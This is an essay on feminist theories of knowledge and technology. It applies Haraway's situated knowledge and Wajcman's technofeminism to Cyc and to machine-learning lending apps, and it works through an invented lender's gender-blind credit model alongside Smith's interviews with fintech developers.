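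Haraway shares much of this. She thinks there is good reason to trust the view from below, because people whom a system disadvantages are less likely to believe that it has no point of view. But she denies that there is one feminist standpoint, since women's positions differ in too many ways. Harding also came to write of standpoints in the plural, so the remaining difference is largely one of emphasis, with Haraway paying more attention to what can go wrong when researchers start from below, as Harding recommends.

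Haraway most strongly rejects the idea that identity guarantees insight. She warns that researchers may romanticise less powerful people, or claim to speak from a position they do not occupy. Seeing from below takes at least as much skill as using the most advanced scientific instruments, and accounts from below need the same critical examination as any others. People also lack direct access to themselves, so being a woman does not in itself tell anyone how gender works. Subjugated people may even want the god's position, and some get it. Haraway writes that, at most, subjugation "might be a visual clue". A recruiter who has taken a career break may notice what is wrong with the rule about gaps, but she may also have risen in the firm by enforcing it.

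### Does the thesis refute itself?

Haraway's claim that all knowledge comes from a particular position must itself come from one, but it can still be true. A ship's lookout sees a rock from one spot on deck, and the rock is there for the whole crew. A critic may ask why anybody elsewhere should accept Haraway's claim, but that objection only works against a relativist, who says that claims are true only for the people who hold them and still expects everyone to agree. Haraway is also open about her own position. She writes as a feminist in the United States of the late 1980s, and she attributes some of her prejudices to spending too much time at a microscope as a young woman.

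The word "all" is harder to defend. Everyone who adds 7 and 5 gets 12, and it is difficult to see what their position contributes. Haraway means to include the exact sciences, but she takes most of her examples from biology, imaging and the military. A defender can plausibly say that position affects which problems mathematicians choose and how others use the results, but this is a weaker claim than saying that it affects the results themselves. Situated knowledge is most informative where people have to choose categories, as when they decide what counts as "qualified" or "creditworthy".

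### The bias paradox

The philosopher Louise Antony raised a more difficult objection in 1993. *The bias paradox*, an article named after the problem, traces it to two commitments of many feminist philosophers, who reject the concept of impartial objectivity but also want to assert the oppression of women as a fact. Without impartiality, at least as an ideal, they seem to have no principle for preferring their own view to a sexist one. When they criticise a scientist for being partial, their own theory implies that everyone else is partial too.

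Antony answered that some biases are useful. Children could not learn a language from the fragments they hear unless they were disposed to guess in some ways and not in others. Whether a given bias leads people towards the truth or away from it is then an empirical question.

In 2006, Kristina Rolin treated the problem as a tension within standpoint theory between the claim that all knowledge is partial and the claim that some standpoints are better than others. Her solution was a contextual account of justification, in which people may hold a belief until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. They must then defend it with premises that both sides accept for the moment, but they do not need a view from nowhere to do so. Engqvist (2020), in another article called *The Bias Paradox*, denies that standpoint theories contradict themselves.

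Much of the paradox depends on a double meaning, since "partial" can mean incomplete or one-sided. A witness who saw only the end of a car accident has an incomplete view, while the driver's brother may have a one-sided view. A court can check both accounts against the skid marks without finding a witness who saw everything. Similarly, a feminist can fault a study for ignoring evidence without claiming to have no position of her own.

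In the handbook chapter *Philosophy of Science*, Rolin describes the challenge as explaining how some biases can harm knowledge while others benefit it. One approach she considers is the philosopher Helen Longino's critical contextual empiricism, which treats objectivity as a quality of communities. A community is more objective the better it exposes its members' assumptions to criticism. This is close to Haraway's idea of conversation but more definite. Haraway gives no procedure for cases in which two groups each admit where they stand and still disagree.

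### Does oppression give people an epistemic advantage?

Standpoint theorists hold that oppressed people tend to be better placed to understand their oppression. The philosopher Lidal Dror accepted in 2023 that they tend to have more relevant experience and more motivation to think about it, but argued that nothing in principle stops other people from learning the same things by listening, reading and studying statistics. Dror makes one exception, for claims whose truth depends on what an experience feels like. On Dror's account, privileged people who could have found out about oppression are often to blame for not knowing.

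Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* builds on Dror by asking where people should look for evidence, rather than whom they should believe ("zetetic" means concerned with inquiry). If an inquirer can find out only which groups people belong to, she has reason to seek evidence from the oppressed, using membership as a proxy for experience she cannot observe. The proxy can mislead her, because an oppressed group may have an elite whose experience is quite different.

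Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, defend another kind of advantage, arguing that emotions can give marginalised people some knowledge of how oppression works. Anger at a refusal might well alert an applicant to a real pattern, though she could feel just as angry about a refusal that had nothing to do with her gender.

No single group is best placed to know everything about lending. A woman refused a loan knows which document she lacked and what she would have done with the money. Without the bank's records, she cannot tell that the bank refused 40% of women and 25% of men. An analyst at the bank can work out those percentages, but has no record of the women who never applied.

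### Whose common sense was in Cyc?

In *Artificial Knowing* (1998), the feminist philosopher Alison Adam drew on Haraway and other feminist theorists to examine the artificial intelligence of her day. One of her main cases was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to give computers common sense.

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (*CYC*, 1985) wanted to fix what they called brittleness, the tendency of programs to fail on problems their builders did not foresee. One program for diagnosing skin diseases, given a description of a rusty old car, diagnosed measles. Lenat (1995) recalled that he and Shepherd thought they had little chance of success but saw no alternative to trying. Their staff read newspaper articles and encyclopedia entries, and typed in both the facts and whatever the writer had assumed readers already knew. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes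 a four-decade project by about 50 people, who wrote and checked each rule by hand.

Adam asked whose common sense this was. Lenat assumed that everyone shared it, and gave a professor, a waitress, a six-year-old child and a lawyer as examples. *Constructing Common Sense* (Sherron, 2000) quotes Adam's reply that these people could easily have different ideas of what everybody knows. Cyc's builders also labelled some of its contents as beliefs and others as knowledge. *Semantic Encyclopedias and Boolean Dreams* (Provo, 2022) explains that Adam took this as evidence that the builders had made themselves the standard of a "non-weird" person, a term she borrowed from the philosopher Richard Foley. She also suggested that Cyc might include capitalism and Marxism as separate world views but leave out feminist economics, which counts women's unpaid work.

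Adam's best-known example is a rule about driving. The builders entered as knowledge the claim that a driver in the United States in the mid or late twentieth century was unlikely to get a speeding ticket for going less than five miles an hour over the limit. *Artificial Knowing Otherwise* (Keyes and Creel, 2022) recounts Adam's objection that the chance of a ticket may also depend on the driver's gender, age and race and on the type of car.

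Tickets at that speed are rare for all groups, so a builder could reply that the rule is true for everyone. Suppose one driver gets a ticket on 1 in 1,000 such trips and another on 5 in 1,000. "Unlikely" is correct for both. But if each trip is independent, the first driver has an 18% chance of at least one ticket over 200 trips, and the second has a 63% chance. The rule is good advice for the first driver and bad advice for the second, because its builders chose a level of detail that suited drivers like the first.

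Adam's evidence about Cyc is weak. The system was proprietary, and Provo notes that critics mostly had to rely on second-hand accounts. Adam complained that the builders published only simple examples, on which agreement comes easily. Her complaint is reasonable, but it also means she could judge only a small part of a very large collection. Her argument is better supported for Soar, a rival system whose designers based its problem-solving on experiments with people. The subjects were young male students at one American university, and the designers did not think this affected how general their theory was.

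The builders of Cyc did acknowledge their position in one respect, by calling its contents "TheWorldAsTheBuildersOfCycBelieveItToBe". Sherron, who agrees with much of Adam's criticism, cites this openness in defence of Cyc. Its designers could divide its knowledge into "microtheories", separate contexts that may contradict one another, and tag each with the people who wrote it. A user who got a strange answer could trace it to those people. Sherron admits that Cyc did not yet include multiple perspectives, but she thinks its structure would allow them.

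A label alone does not meet Haraway's standard. She wants people to be answerable for what they see, and drivers whom the police often stopped had no way to get the speeding rule changed. Microtheories would help only if the company let such drivers write some, and somebody would still have to decide which one applied to a given question. Adam also doubted that human common sense is divided into separate compartments.

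Sherron's defence depends on Cyc's rules being explicit. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) points out that large language models' knowledge about the world is mostly implicit. An engineer could find the speeding rule in Cyc and look up who wrote it, but a language model may give the same advice without containing a rule that someone wrote. Critics can still compare its answers for different drivers. If the answers favour one group, an obvious remedy is to add data about the others, but Keyes and Creel warn that this can leave the same people in control. When critics showed that facial recognition software was biased, companies used the criticism to justify collecting a wider range of faces.

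## How do the two frameworks read the same lending algorithm?

Technofeminism is a theory of how people make technologies and gender relations together, while situated knowledge is a theory of how people come to know things, whether or not a machine is involved. Cockburn and Ormrod's questions about the microwave oven differ from Adam's question about Cyc in the same way. Cockburn and Ormrod asked about making and using a thing: who designed the oven, who assembled it and who ended up cooking with it. Adam asked about knowledge, specifically whose common sense the builders of Cyc had typed in.

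Someone could accept technofeminism and reject situated knowledge, or the reverse. An economist might agree that women's and men's jobs affect lending software but believe that a neutral observer could describe the whole process. A philosopher might agree that every lender sees borrowers from a limited position but find no sign that gender affected a particular product.

Researchers who use both theories can easily merge them. In *The Gendered Algorithm*, Genevieve Smith (2025) used both to study apps that lend money based on data from applicants' phones. She took much the same lesson from each, that developers' backgrounds influence their design choices. Both theories include this idea, but it leaves out technofeminism's claim that a product can in turn change gender relations, and Haraway's demand that people take responsibility for the position they see from.

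### What Wajcman took from Haraway, and what she rejected

Wajcman devotes a chapter of *TechnoFeminism* to Haraway, mostly to her writing on cyborgs. A cyborg is an organism with machine parts, such as an animal with an implant. Haraway's 1985 manifesto used the cyborg as an image for people who no longer fit the old divisions between human and machine or man and woman. Wajcman welcomed this image as a cure for the fear of technology she saw in radical feminism.

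She also drew on Haraway's retelling of how Robert Boyle demonstrated an air pump in the 1660s to gentlemen whose word counted because they seemed to have no stake in the result. Women could not be witnesses, and the Royal Society in London admitted none until 1945. Haraway complained that scholars of science treat gender only as a question of who was present, overlooking that scientific practice also helps to shape gender. This is very close to Wajcman's claim that gender and technology take shape together.

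Wajcman criticizes Haraway for expecting too much of new technology and putting meaning before material conditions. Haraway had written that she enjoyed the idea of a tomato with a gene from a cold-water fish, and that such science might bring good surprises. Wajcman replies that people have worn spectacles and artificial limbs for centuries, and that changing the body often reinforces ideas about gender. In the thirty years before she wrote, about two million American women had breast enlargements.

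Wajcman objects that Haraway focuses mostly on meanings, even though what Haraway calls her "material-semiotic" approach studies things as both physical objects and carriers of meaning. Wajcman argues that a new image of the self doesn't give anyone a better job. When Haraway does offer a practical model, she chooses the Danish consensus conference, in which panels of citizens debate government policy on technology. Wajcman approves of these panels but finds them "strangely pedestrian" as an example of cyborg radicalism.

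Haraway's writing on cyborgs is less one-sided than this suggests. In a long passage of the manifesto, part of which *Haraway Part 7* reproduces, she argues that work is being "feminized" for men as well as women, meaning that employers can take workers on and drop them at will, and that their working day has no real limit. In a later book she discussed OncoMouse, a patented mouse that scientists had engineered to develop breast cancer, and asked who would benefit from it. Between 1980 and 1991, death rates from the disease rose by 21% among African American women and did not change among white women.

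Wajcman knows these passages. She says that work fades from Haraway's later books, and that Haraway's argument about breast cancer relies on the ordinary statistics and categories that Haraway questions elsewhere. She blames Haraway's followers more than Haraway, and by 2010 she was writing that people had too often read Haraway as uncritically accepting everything digital.

### Does the criticism apply to *Situated Knowledges*?

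Wajcman's notes cite the cyborg manifesto and two of Haraway's later books, but not the 1988 essay. She mentions situated knowledge with approval, because it doesn't assume that all women share one perspective, and she grants that her own theory is situated too. She also applies the idea to her colleagues, complaining that scholars of technology write as if their own methods were politically neutral.

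In the 1988 essay, Haraway calls the spread of imaging devices "unregulated gluttony", so the charge of expecting too much from new technology does not fit it. In a note she discusses a science fiction story by John Varley about a paraplegic woman who can move freely only with a very expensive device. An entertainment company owns the device and sells recordings of the woman's experiences, and she can keep it only while she works for the company. Haraway is interested in who owns the device and what the woman has to give up for it.

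The charge about material conditions fits better. Haraway insists that there is a real world, and a chart in her notes lists the division of labour and material culture among the dimensions of gender, but she does not explain how a division of labour arises or why it lasts. She has more to say about categories, arguing that the things people study have no fixed boundaries until somebody draws them. Her argument helps explain why a lender sorts applicants into "formal" and "informal" workers, but not why fewer women have formal jobs. This is a good reason not to study a lender with her thesis alone, though it is no objection to the thesis itself, since a theory of knowledge does not have to explain the labour market.

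Wajcman's later work draws on both frameworks. Johnson notes that in their chapter on AI, Wajcman and Young refer to earlier criticism of the "view from nowhere".

### A lender with 1,400 applicants

An invented lender shows how the two frameworks differ in use. It receives applications from 1,000 men, 600 of whom have formal jobs, and 400 women, 120 of whom do. Women repay 95% of the time and men 90%, whether or not they have formal jobs. People with formal jobs borrow $100 and everyone else borrows $40. The lender earns 15% on each loan that is repaid, loses the full amount of each loan that isn't, and spends $3 administering each loan.

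The figures make the pattern easy to see but exaggerate it. Smith's interviewees reported that women borrow less and repay better. But she also cites data showing that up to 92% of working women and 87% of working men in low-income countries are in informal employment, a much narrower gap than the one in the figures here.

For a man with a formal job, the expected profit is 0.90 × $15 − 0.10 × $100 − $3 = $0.50. For a woman without one, it is 0.95 × $6 − 0.05 × $40 − $3 = $0.70. The same calculation gives the other two figures in the table.

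| Group | Applicants | Repay | Loan | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, formal job | 600 | 90% | $100 | $0.50 |
| Women, formal job | 120 | 95% | $100 | $6.25 |
| Men, informal work | 400 | 90% | $40 | −$1.60 |
| Women, informal work | 280 | 95% | $40 | $0.70 |

The lender uses a gender-blind model, and the only feature it gives the model is whether the applicant has a formal job. The software can therefore compare only two groups, the 720 applicants with formal jobs and the 680 without. If the target variable is repayment, the calculation is:

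- Formal: (600 × 0.90 + 120 × 0.95) ÷ 720 = 654 ÷ 720 = 90.8%
- Informal: (400 × 0.90 + 280 × 0.95) ÷ 680 = 626 ÷ 680 = 92.1%

Informal workers get the better score, so having a formal job counts slightly against an applicant. Yet in this example, a formal job has no effect on whether an applicant repays. Informal workers score higher only because 41% of them are women, compared with 17% of formal workers. Employment acts as a proxy for gender, although nobody at the lender intended it to.

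If the target variable is profit, the order reverses:

- Formal: (600 × $0.50 + 120 × $6.25) ÷ 720 = $1,050 ÷ 720 = $1.46
- Informal: (400 × −$1.60 + 280 × $0.70) ÷ 680 = −$444 ÷ 680 = −$0.65

The lender now approves everyone with a formal job and refuses everyone else, so it approves 60% of the men and 30% of the women. It refuses 280 women who would have earned it $0.70 each, because the model has no information that separates them from 400 men in the same category on whom it would have lost $1.60 each.

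The order reverses because a larger loan earns more interest. Without the $3 running cost, the lender would still make more on the average formal loan ($4.46) than on the average informal one ($2.35), but it would approve both groups. The cost is 3% of a $100 loan but 7.5% of a $40 loan, and it turns the average informal loan into a loss. To break even, the lender needs 89.6% of its large loans and 93.5% of its small ones to be repaid. Men with formal jobs just pass the threshold for large loans. Women in informal work pass the threshold for small loans, but the informal group as a whole, at 92.1%, does not.

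### Adding gender, or something close to it

If the lender gave the model gender as well as employment, it would approve the 280 women and earn another $196, but still refuse the 400 men in informal work. A man and a woman with otherwise identical applications could then get different answers, and he would lose out because of how other men repay, however reliable he was himself. Many laws would treat that as discrimination.

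A lender can approve many of the women in informal work without recording gender. Suppose it uses phone data to identify applicants who share a handset with a relative, and that 80% of the women in informal work do so and 20% of the men. This feature picks out 224 women and 80 men. If sharing a phone has no effect of its own on repayment, the average profit on this group is (224 × $0.70 − 80 × $1.60) ÷ 304, or about $0.09, so the lender approves them. Any feature that picked out a group of informal workers of whom at least 70% were women would have the same effect.

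| Target variable and features | Men approved | Women approved | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit; employment only | 60% | 30% | $1,050 |
| Repayment, with a cut-off of 91%; employment only | 40% | 70% | −$444 |
| Profit; employment and phone sharing | 68% | 86% | $1,079 |
| Profit; employment and gender | 60% | 100% | $1,246 |

The first three models are all gender-blind, but one favours men and two favour women. An outsider who knows only that a lender has left gender out can therefore predict almost nothing about how women will fare. The result depends on the target, the other features and how women's circumstances differ from men's. The table also shows that choosing repayment as the target would not be a simple remedy, because a lender using that model would lose money on its borrowers as a group and need a subsidy to continue.

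### Jobs, phones and the cost of a small loan

A technofeminist would start by asking what happened before the data were collected that left 60% of the men but only 30% of the women with formal jobs. Employers may expect unbroken hours, as Wajcman said of scientific careers. The model then turns this difference in employment into a difference in access to money.

The gap between men and women also depends on who could apply. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women in the area wanted a loan, but 600 of the women could not apply because they had no smartphone. The lender's own figures, which cover only applicants, show that it approved men at twice the rate of women. Out of everyone who wanted a loan, it lent to 60% of the men and 12% of the women, a ratio of five to one. Real gaps in phone access are smaller than in this example. Smith cites survey research that found women in low- and middle-income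 countries are 20% less likely than men to use the internet on a mobile phone.

The running cost would interest a technofeminist too, because people decide how a lender operates. If the lender could cut that cost from $3 to $2.30, perhaps by sending reminders automatically instead of paying staff to call, it would earn about five cents on each loan to the informal group and would approve all 1,400 applicants. MacKenzie and Wajcman suggested that cost calculations can bring gender into a design without anyone mentioning women. That happens in this example because a fixed cost is a larger share of a small loan, and the women who apply are more likely than the men to need small loans.

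A technofeminist analysis also covers what happens after the lending decision. In a household with one payslip, the payslip will often be the husband's. A couple who need money for the wife's market stall will then apply in his name, the money will arrive in his account, and the repayments will build up his credit record. She may now need his agreement to buy stock. The software would have strengthened the arrangement that produced its data, which is what Wajcman means when she calls technology both a source and a consequence of gender relations. Wajcman would add that users have some agency. Some women might borrow through a friend who has a payslip, a use the lender never planned.

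Technofeminism does not settle which target the lender should choose. It can also draw attention away from the men in informal work. The lender refuses 400 of these men, compared with 280 women, and the men gain nothing if it starts to use gender. Within each type of job, the lender treats women and men exactly alike, so someone could fairly say that it discriminates by employment and not by gender. It is also accurate to say that the rule produces a gender gap in approval rates, all of which comes from who holds which jobs.

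### Whose idea of a good borrower?

Someone who follows Haraway would begin with the target variable, because one of her questions is "What to see for?" The lender is looking for customers who will cover its costs. By that standard, a woman who always repays $40 is a worse customer than a man who always repays $100, because the lender earns $3 on each of her loans and $12 on each of his. A market trader might call a loan good if it arrives before market day and she can repay it without selling her scales. A government that subsidises small businesses might care most about how many survive. A column headed "profit" or "repaid" does not show that anyone chose between these purposes.

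Suppose the lender tells a refused woman that she is not creditworthy. The lender is describing the average profit on a category it drew up, but presents this as a fact about her that anyone would find from any position, and she has no way to challenge it. To meet Haraway's standard, the lender could explain that a $40 loan costs it $3 to run, that it loses money on the average applicant without a payslip, and that it has no information to tell her apart from the others. She could dispute that, for example by showing receipts for the stall fee she has paid every week for six years.

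Haraway's writing on boundaries shows why the receipts matter. "Informal" workers are not a natural group, since the category includes both a woman who has run the same stall for years and a man who arrived in town last month. If stall receipts predict repayment, the lender could divide the category by something applicants have done, which would also help the reliable men. The lender would need the traders' knowledge to think of this and its own records to test it.

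The same reasoning applies to leaving out gender. A lender may truthfully say that its model does not use gender, but if it has no record of gender, nobody can check how women fare. Haraway is not suspicious of numbers, though people sometimes say she is. Wajcman quotes her as demanding competent staff and proper funding for the offices that "produce reliable statistics".

A lender could acknowledge its position by publishing its target, categories and costs, and still refuse the same 280 women. Situated knowledge also gives no reason to expect that women rather than men will lose out, because that depends on jobs, phones and loan sizes. Some of what the lender knows hardly depends on its position. Given the figures and the rule, a trader and a banker will both calculate a loss of $0.65 on the average informal loan.

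### What would count against each framework?

The technofeminist account of this lender predicts that if women held formal jobs as often as men, 240 of the 400 women would have one, and the lender would approve 60% of both women and men. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing real lenders across regions. It would be wrong if women's approval rates were as far behind men's in places where women and men had similar jobs, incomes and phones as they are elsewhere. A technofeminist could always suggest some other gender difference, but doing so after every failed prediction would make the claim untestable.

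The claim that lending in turn affects gender relations needs a separate test. Researchers could follow women whose scores fell just above and just below the cut-off, who should be much alike except that some got a loan. If the two groups had the same income and the same say over household money after several years, the lender's decisions would not have changed gender relations in any way the researchers could measure.

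The general thesis that all knowledge comes from a position is philosophical, and no single result could refute it. Its application to lenders is easier to test. If the choice of target expresses somebody's purpose, different purposes should lead to different decisions, but sometimes they will not. If every applicant in the example borrowed $100, profit would rise and fall with repayment, so ranking applicants by either target would give the same order. It would then matter much less whose idea of a good borrower the lender had used.

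Haraway's preference for views from below also implies that traders could help a lender judge credit risk better, which can be tested. A lender could build one model with its own analysts and another after asking traders what the categories leave out, then compare the two on new loans. If the traders' suggestions rarely improved the predictions or uncovered a group that the lender had wrongly refused, there would be little reason to expect their perspective to improve knowledge of credit risk. The traders might still have a right to a say in rules that affect them, but on grounds of fairness rather than knowledge.

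## What did interviews with makers of lending apps find?

Lenders rarely let outsiders inspect their models, so Smith interviewed the people who build the models about how they think about lending. Her study covers financial technology companies, or fintechs, that apply machine learning to phone data. Their loans are usually small, short-term and expensive. India and Kenya are two of the biggest markets, but many of the firms, including Branch and Tala, have roots in California. By 2023, Branch and Tala had more than ten million users between them.

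For her Oxford doctoral thesis, Smith invited over 160 people and interviewed 25, each for about an hour, between August 2023 and February 2024. They worked for or with 18 companies. Nineteen were employees, mostly in senior posts, and the others were investors, funders or research partners. Eighteen were men, and only one of the seven women worked in data science. Fifteen people lived in the United States and one in Kenya. Smith admits that recruiting some interviewees through others may have favoured people already interested in gender and AI. Several people consulted company lawyers before talking to her or withdrew at the last minute. She did not watch anyone at work or examine a model. The interviewees' names below are pseudonyms.

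### From good character to finance apps

The apps' model of a good borrower comes from American lenders, who used to judge people by "capital, capacity, character". Capital meant what people owned and owed, capacity meant their work and business record, and character meant their honesty, habits and local reputation. Smith relies on Josh Lauer's 2017 history of American consumer credit. According to Lauer, lenders saw repayment as a moral question, so a hard-working person with little property could still deserve credit. A woman's chances of getting credit depended largely on whether she had a husband.

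In 1958 Bill Fair and Earl Isaac introduced computerised credit scoring. Scorers used whatever correlated with repayment, sometimes the age of an applicant's car or the first letter of a surname. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 barred American lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Lenders then turned to permitted variables such as occupation and home ownership, which carried much of the same information. According to Lauer, lenders refused women mostly because women earned less and often left work to raise children, not out of simple prejudice, so the scores reflected a real inequality.

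American companies then took credit scoring abroad. The credit bureau TransUnion helped set up India's first bureau in 2000 and had a leading role in Kenya's first licensed bureau in 2010. Amir, an interviewee, worked for the Indian offshoots of two American bureaus before co-founding a lending company. Kamal, who runs another Indian lender, said that every bank in the world looks for the ability and intent to repay.

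Smith treats this as an American idea that spread abroad. The history of the bureaus supports her, but any lender has reason to wonder whether a borrower is able and willing to pay. Lenders differ more in how they find out. Savings cooperatives, for example, may rely on members' ties to one another and on how regularly they take part, without giving each person a score.

The apps estimate ability to repay from bank and mobile-money transactions, text messages that record payments, and sometimes payslips. A steady, formal job counts in an applicant's favour. Willingness to repay is harder to estimate, and the firms look at data such as gambling apps, other loan apps and the applicant's contacts. One company uses a questionnaire to compute what its founder called an "integrity coefficient".

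Dante, who works for an American firm that builds models for lenders, said that customers with more than 12 finance apps were over twice as risky as those with fewer than five. He said people who took a great many selfies were also worse at repaying. His firm did not try to explain these patterns, though he suggested vanity. A plausible explanation for the first is that someone with a dozen loan apps may be borrowing from one to repay another. Selfies might stand in for age, gender or a phone with a good camera, so the correlation alone does not show that people who take many of them have bad character.

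### "Leave it to the machine"

Throughout the interviews, Smith found two beliefs that she associates with Silicon Valley. One is that data are the truth, or as Amir put it, "Data will never lie." The other is that machine learning is objective and people should interfere with it as little as possible. Dante's phrase for this was "leave it to the machine".

The interviewees preferred machines because human lenders can be prejudiced. Sarah, who helps to lead a lender in East Africa, said that if applicants came to her office, she would probably judge by their looks whether they could repay, which doesn't happen when they apply through her app. Studies of microfinance (small loans to poor people) have found that loan officers discriminate against women. A model removes the officer's prejudice from the decision, but it can still apply a rule that works against women or learn from records that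 leave them out.

Most firms also kept gender out of their models, partly because India and Kenya forbid lenders to use sex in loan decisions. Kumar, a data scientist in India, said his company's board was strict about not bringing gender up. Chris, who runs a scoring firm in Europe, said he did not track gender at all, because it could introduce bias. His firm therefore cannot tell whether it scores women and men differently.

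Several interviewees knew that a model can infer gender from other features. Gary, who leads a firm with operations in Asia, said it "definitely gets learned". John, the American founder of a large lender, concluded that adding gender as a feature would be unnecessary because the model could infer it anyway. He may be nearly right about a model with hundreds of features. But the invented lender in the previous section used only one feature, which predicted gender so poorly that adding gender changed the decision for 280 women.

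Several of the firms entered new markets by making small loans largely at random and waiting to see who repaid, rather than simply trusting old records. This is expensive, but it gives them repayment data that most banks lack, on people whom a model would have refused.

### Who borrows and who repays

Just over half of the interviewees told Smith roughly what share of their borrowers were women. She compared these figures with the Global Gender Gap Index, which ranks 146 countries from most to least gender-equal.

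| Country | Women's share of borrowers, as interviewees recalled it | Rank for gender equality |
|---|---|---|
| India | 20–25% at one firm, 30% at another | 129 |
| Kenya | About 35% at one firm | 75 |
| Mexico | Close to half | 33 |
| Philippines | Close to half | 25 |

Women's share is lower where gender inequality is greater, as technofeminism would predict. But these figures are recollections from people at a handful of firms in four countries that differ in many other ways. Smith asked for written data in every interview and received none. Kumar said nobody at his company had ever raised the question.

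A lender to farmers compared its business in Pakistan and Thailand. In Pakistan, nearly all the farmers in charge of a farm are men. In Thailand, more men work in factories and women run most of the farms, so the company lends mainly to women there. Whether a company's borrowers are mostly men or mostly women can thus depend on how people in a country divide up the work.

Interviewees also said that women got smaller loans, but did not make clear whether the apps offered them less or the women chose to borrow less. They agreed that women repay better, and said this was true for loans of any size. Their explanations, some of them flattering stereotypes, were that women are more disciplined, answer collection calls and do not spend the money on alcohol.

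Research on microfinance has found a similar pattern. Smith cites D'Espallier and colleagues, who in 2011 examined 350 microfinance institutions in 70 countries and found that those with a higher percentage of female clients had fewer write-offs. These institutions also made smaller loans and were less able to cover their costs. In the invented example, women in informal work were reliable but barely profitable for the same reason.

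Two large fintechs told Smith that they estimate lifetime value, the revenue they expect from a customer minus the costs of acquiring and serving that customer. Smith suggests that this favours men in lending because, according to the interviewees, men take larger loans and pay late more often. Her hypothesis is reasonable, but she had no model to test it on. She also cites a survey by the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group, in which 38% of fintechs that did not tailor products to women said that women's lifetime value was higher than men's, compared with 63% of those that did. Some of the other firms may have seen no difference, so they had not necessarily found women less valuable.

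### Encoded gender norms and the objective algorithm paradox

None of the interviewees said they wanted to disadvantage women. Many thought society caused the gap and that closing it was not their responsibility. Smith uses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's term "default discrimination" to explain how a gap can persist without intent. Designers who ignore existing inequalities tend to reproduce them.

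Smith applies this to gender through a concept of Smith's own, encoded gender norms. Smith argues that gender norms cause data, features and access to apps to differ between women and men. Designers who do not account for these differences can build the norms into their systems and reinforce them. If a firm aims only to reach more people without considering gender, women may get less than an equal share of the benefit.

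For example, if a woman's husband manages the household's money, most of the transactions will be on his phone. A model that sees only her phone records might underestimate what the family can afford and offer her a small loan or none. He then remains the one who borrows, as in the household with one payslip. Smith calls such outcomes self-fulfilling prophecies. The interviews are good evidence that the data differ by gender, because the lenders themselves described features and phones that do, but they cannot show that lending strengthened anyone's gender norms.

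In the objective algorithm paradox, developers leave gender out because they believe machine learning is objective, and the omission hides the ways in which the system treats women and men differently. Their confidence keeps them from checking for a problem, which isn't strictly a paradox because it involves no contradiction. This belief only partly explains the omission, since the law would require an Indian lender to keep gender out of loan decisions even if it doubted its model's objectivity. But some Indian lenders record gender when they verify customers' identities, so they could use it to check results without giving it to the model.

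### What the lenders mean by "fair"

In another chapter of her thesis, Smith examines what the lenders mean by fairness. The chapter uses the same 25 interviews, so it adds to the analysis but is not an independent study.

Some interviewees judged fairness by the process. They thought that a model that does not know an applicant's gender cannot be unfair to women, and that an app is fair if anybody with a phone can download it. Others judged fairness by results. Suraj, whose California company lends to day labourers and handcart pullers, considered every such loan fair because banks would not have made it. On this view, the fairest lender is the one that reaches the most people, whoever they are. Benjamin calls the weakness in this argument "do-gooderness", which means letting a technology's good purpose take the place of asking who benefits from it.

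The lenders' best argument is that a model is not biased if its predictions are accurate. John defined bias as being consistently wrong about a group in the same direction. Women in his markets have less money on average than men, so he thought a model that correctly gave them lower scores reflected an inequality without being unfair. A lender that overrode the scores would be lending to people who could not repay and would end up worse off. He thought lending was a poor tool for correcting economic injustice, and complained about "social justice warriors" who want loans shared out equally. Smith accepts much of this. She does not ask for equal numbers of loans and warns that insisting on them could put people into debt they cannot repay.

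John's definition can also be used to test his model. Suppose that women and men with the same score get the same loan, and the women repay more often. The model is then consistently wrong about women in the same direction, which is bias by his definition. A lender can detect this only by comparing predictions with results for each gender, and hardly any of the interviewees described making such a comparison.

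The exception was Megan, who works for a California-based lender and was the only interviewee to describe a statistical measure of fairness. Her team compares losses with revenue across groups of customers. Suppose women borrow $10,000 in total, pay $1,500 in charges and default on $500, while men borrow $30,000, pay $4,500 and default on $3,000. Losses are a third of revenue for women and two-thirds for men, so women are paying too much for the risk they pose. Halving women's charges would make the ratios equal and reward women for repaying better. But Megan mainly compared levels of risk and gave little attention to gender. The ratio also covers only people who got a loan, so a lender could meet the standard while refusing most of the women who applied.

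Megan's company was also the only one with an ethics committee. Hannah, who works for an organisation that funds fintechs, said firms blamed their lack of fairness checks on growth targets agreed with investors. Gary thought nearly every firm in the business was losing money.

Smith proposes the term "situated priorities", arguing that neither situated knowledge nor the social shaping of technology explains how people inside a firm weigh competing goals before building the result into a product. Their priorities depend on both their outlook and their institution, so two lenders can each promise fairness and build different systems. This helps explain why someone like Kumar, who suspected that his models favoured men, did not change them. The concept is a modest addition, since MacKenzie and Wajcman already counted a business plan among the social factors that shape a technology. Following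 one disputed decision through a company would better test whether the concept explains anything new, because people asked about a choice afterwards tend to make it sound tidier than it was.

### Does better repayment show discrimination?

Smith says the finding that women repay better but get fewer and smaller loans points to a potential discriminatory effect and a market inefficiency, since lenders seem to be turning away good customers. Her conclusion does not follow as it stands, although economists have long used a version of this inference to look for discrimination.

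Women's share of borrowers does not by itself show whether lenders approve women less often than men. If women make up a quarter of applicants and a quarter of borrowers, the lender has approved both at the same rate. Interviewees said that fewer women apply, and the phone figures Smith cites suggest how much this could matter. Women are 52% less likely than men to use mobile internet in India and 34% less likely in Kenya. If each country has as many women as men, women make up about 32% of mobile internet users in India and 40% in Kenya. The lenders reported that women made up 20–30% of borrowers in India and about 35% in Kenya. Most of the gender gap among borrowers could therefore exist before anyone opens an app, with a smaller part due to women's decisions about applying and to the scoring itself.

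Another difficulty is that lenders normally see repayment only among the people they approved, and the average approved borrower differs from one whose application was in doubt. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a lender that knows exactly how likely each is to repay and approves everyone with at least a 90% chance.

| Chance of repaying | Women | Men | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 50 | 20 | Approve |
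| 90% | 10 | 60 | Approve |
| 80% | 40 | 20 | Refuse |

The lender approves 60 women and 80 men. Of those approved, 96.7% of the women and 92% of the men repay. Women get fewer loans and repay better, just as the interviewees said, yet the lender has applied one accurate rule to everybody. It would gain nothing by approving more women, because the marginal borrower, the woman closest to the cut-off, has only an 80% chance of repaying. The repayment record of the 50 women at the top doesn't change that chance.

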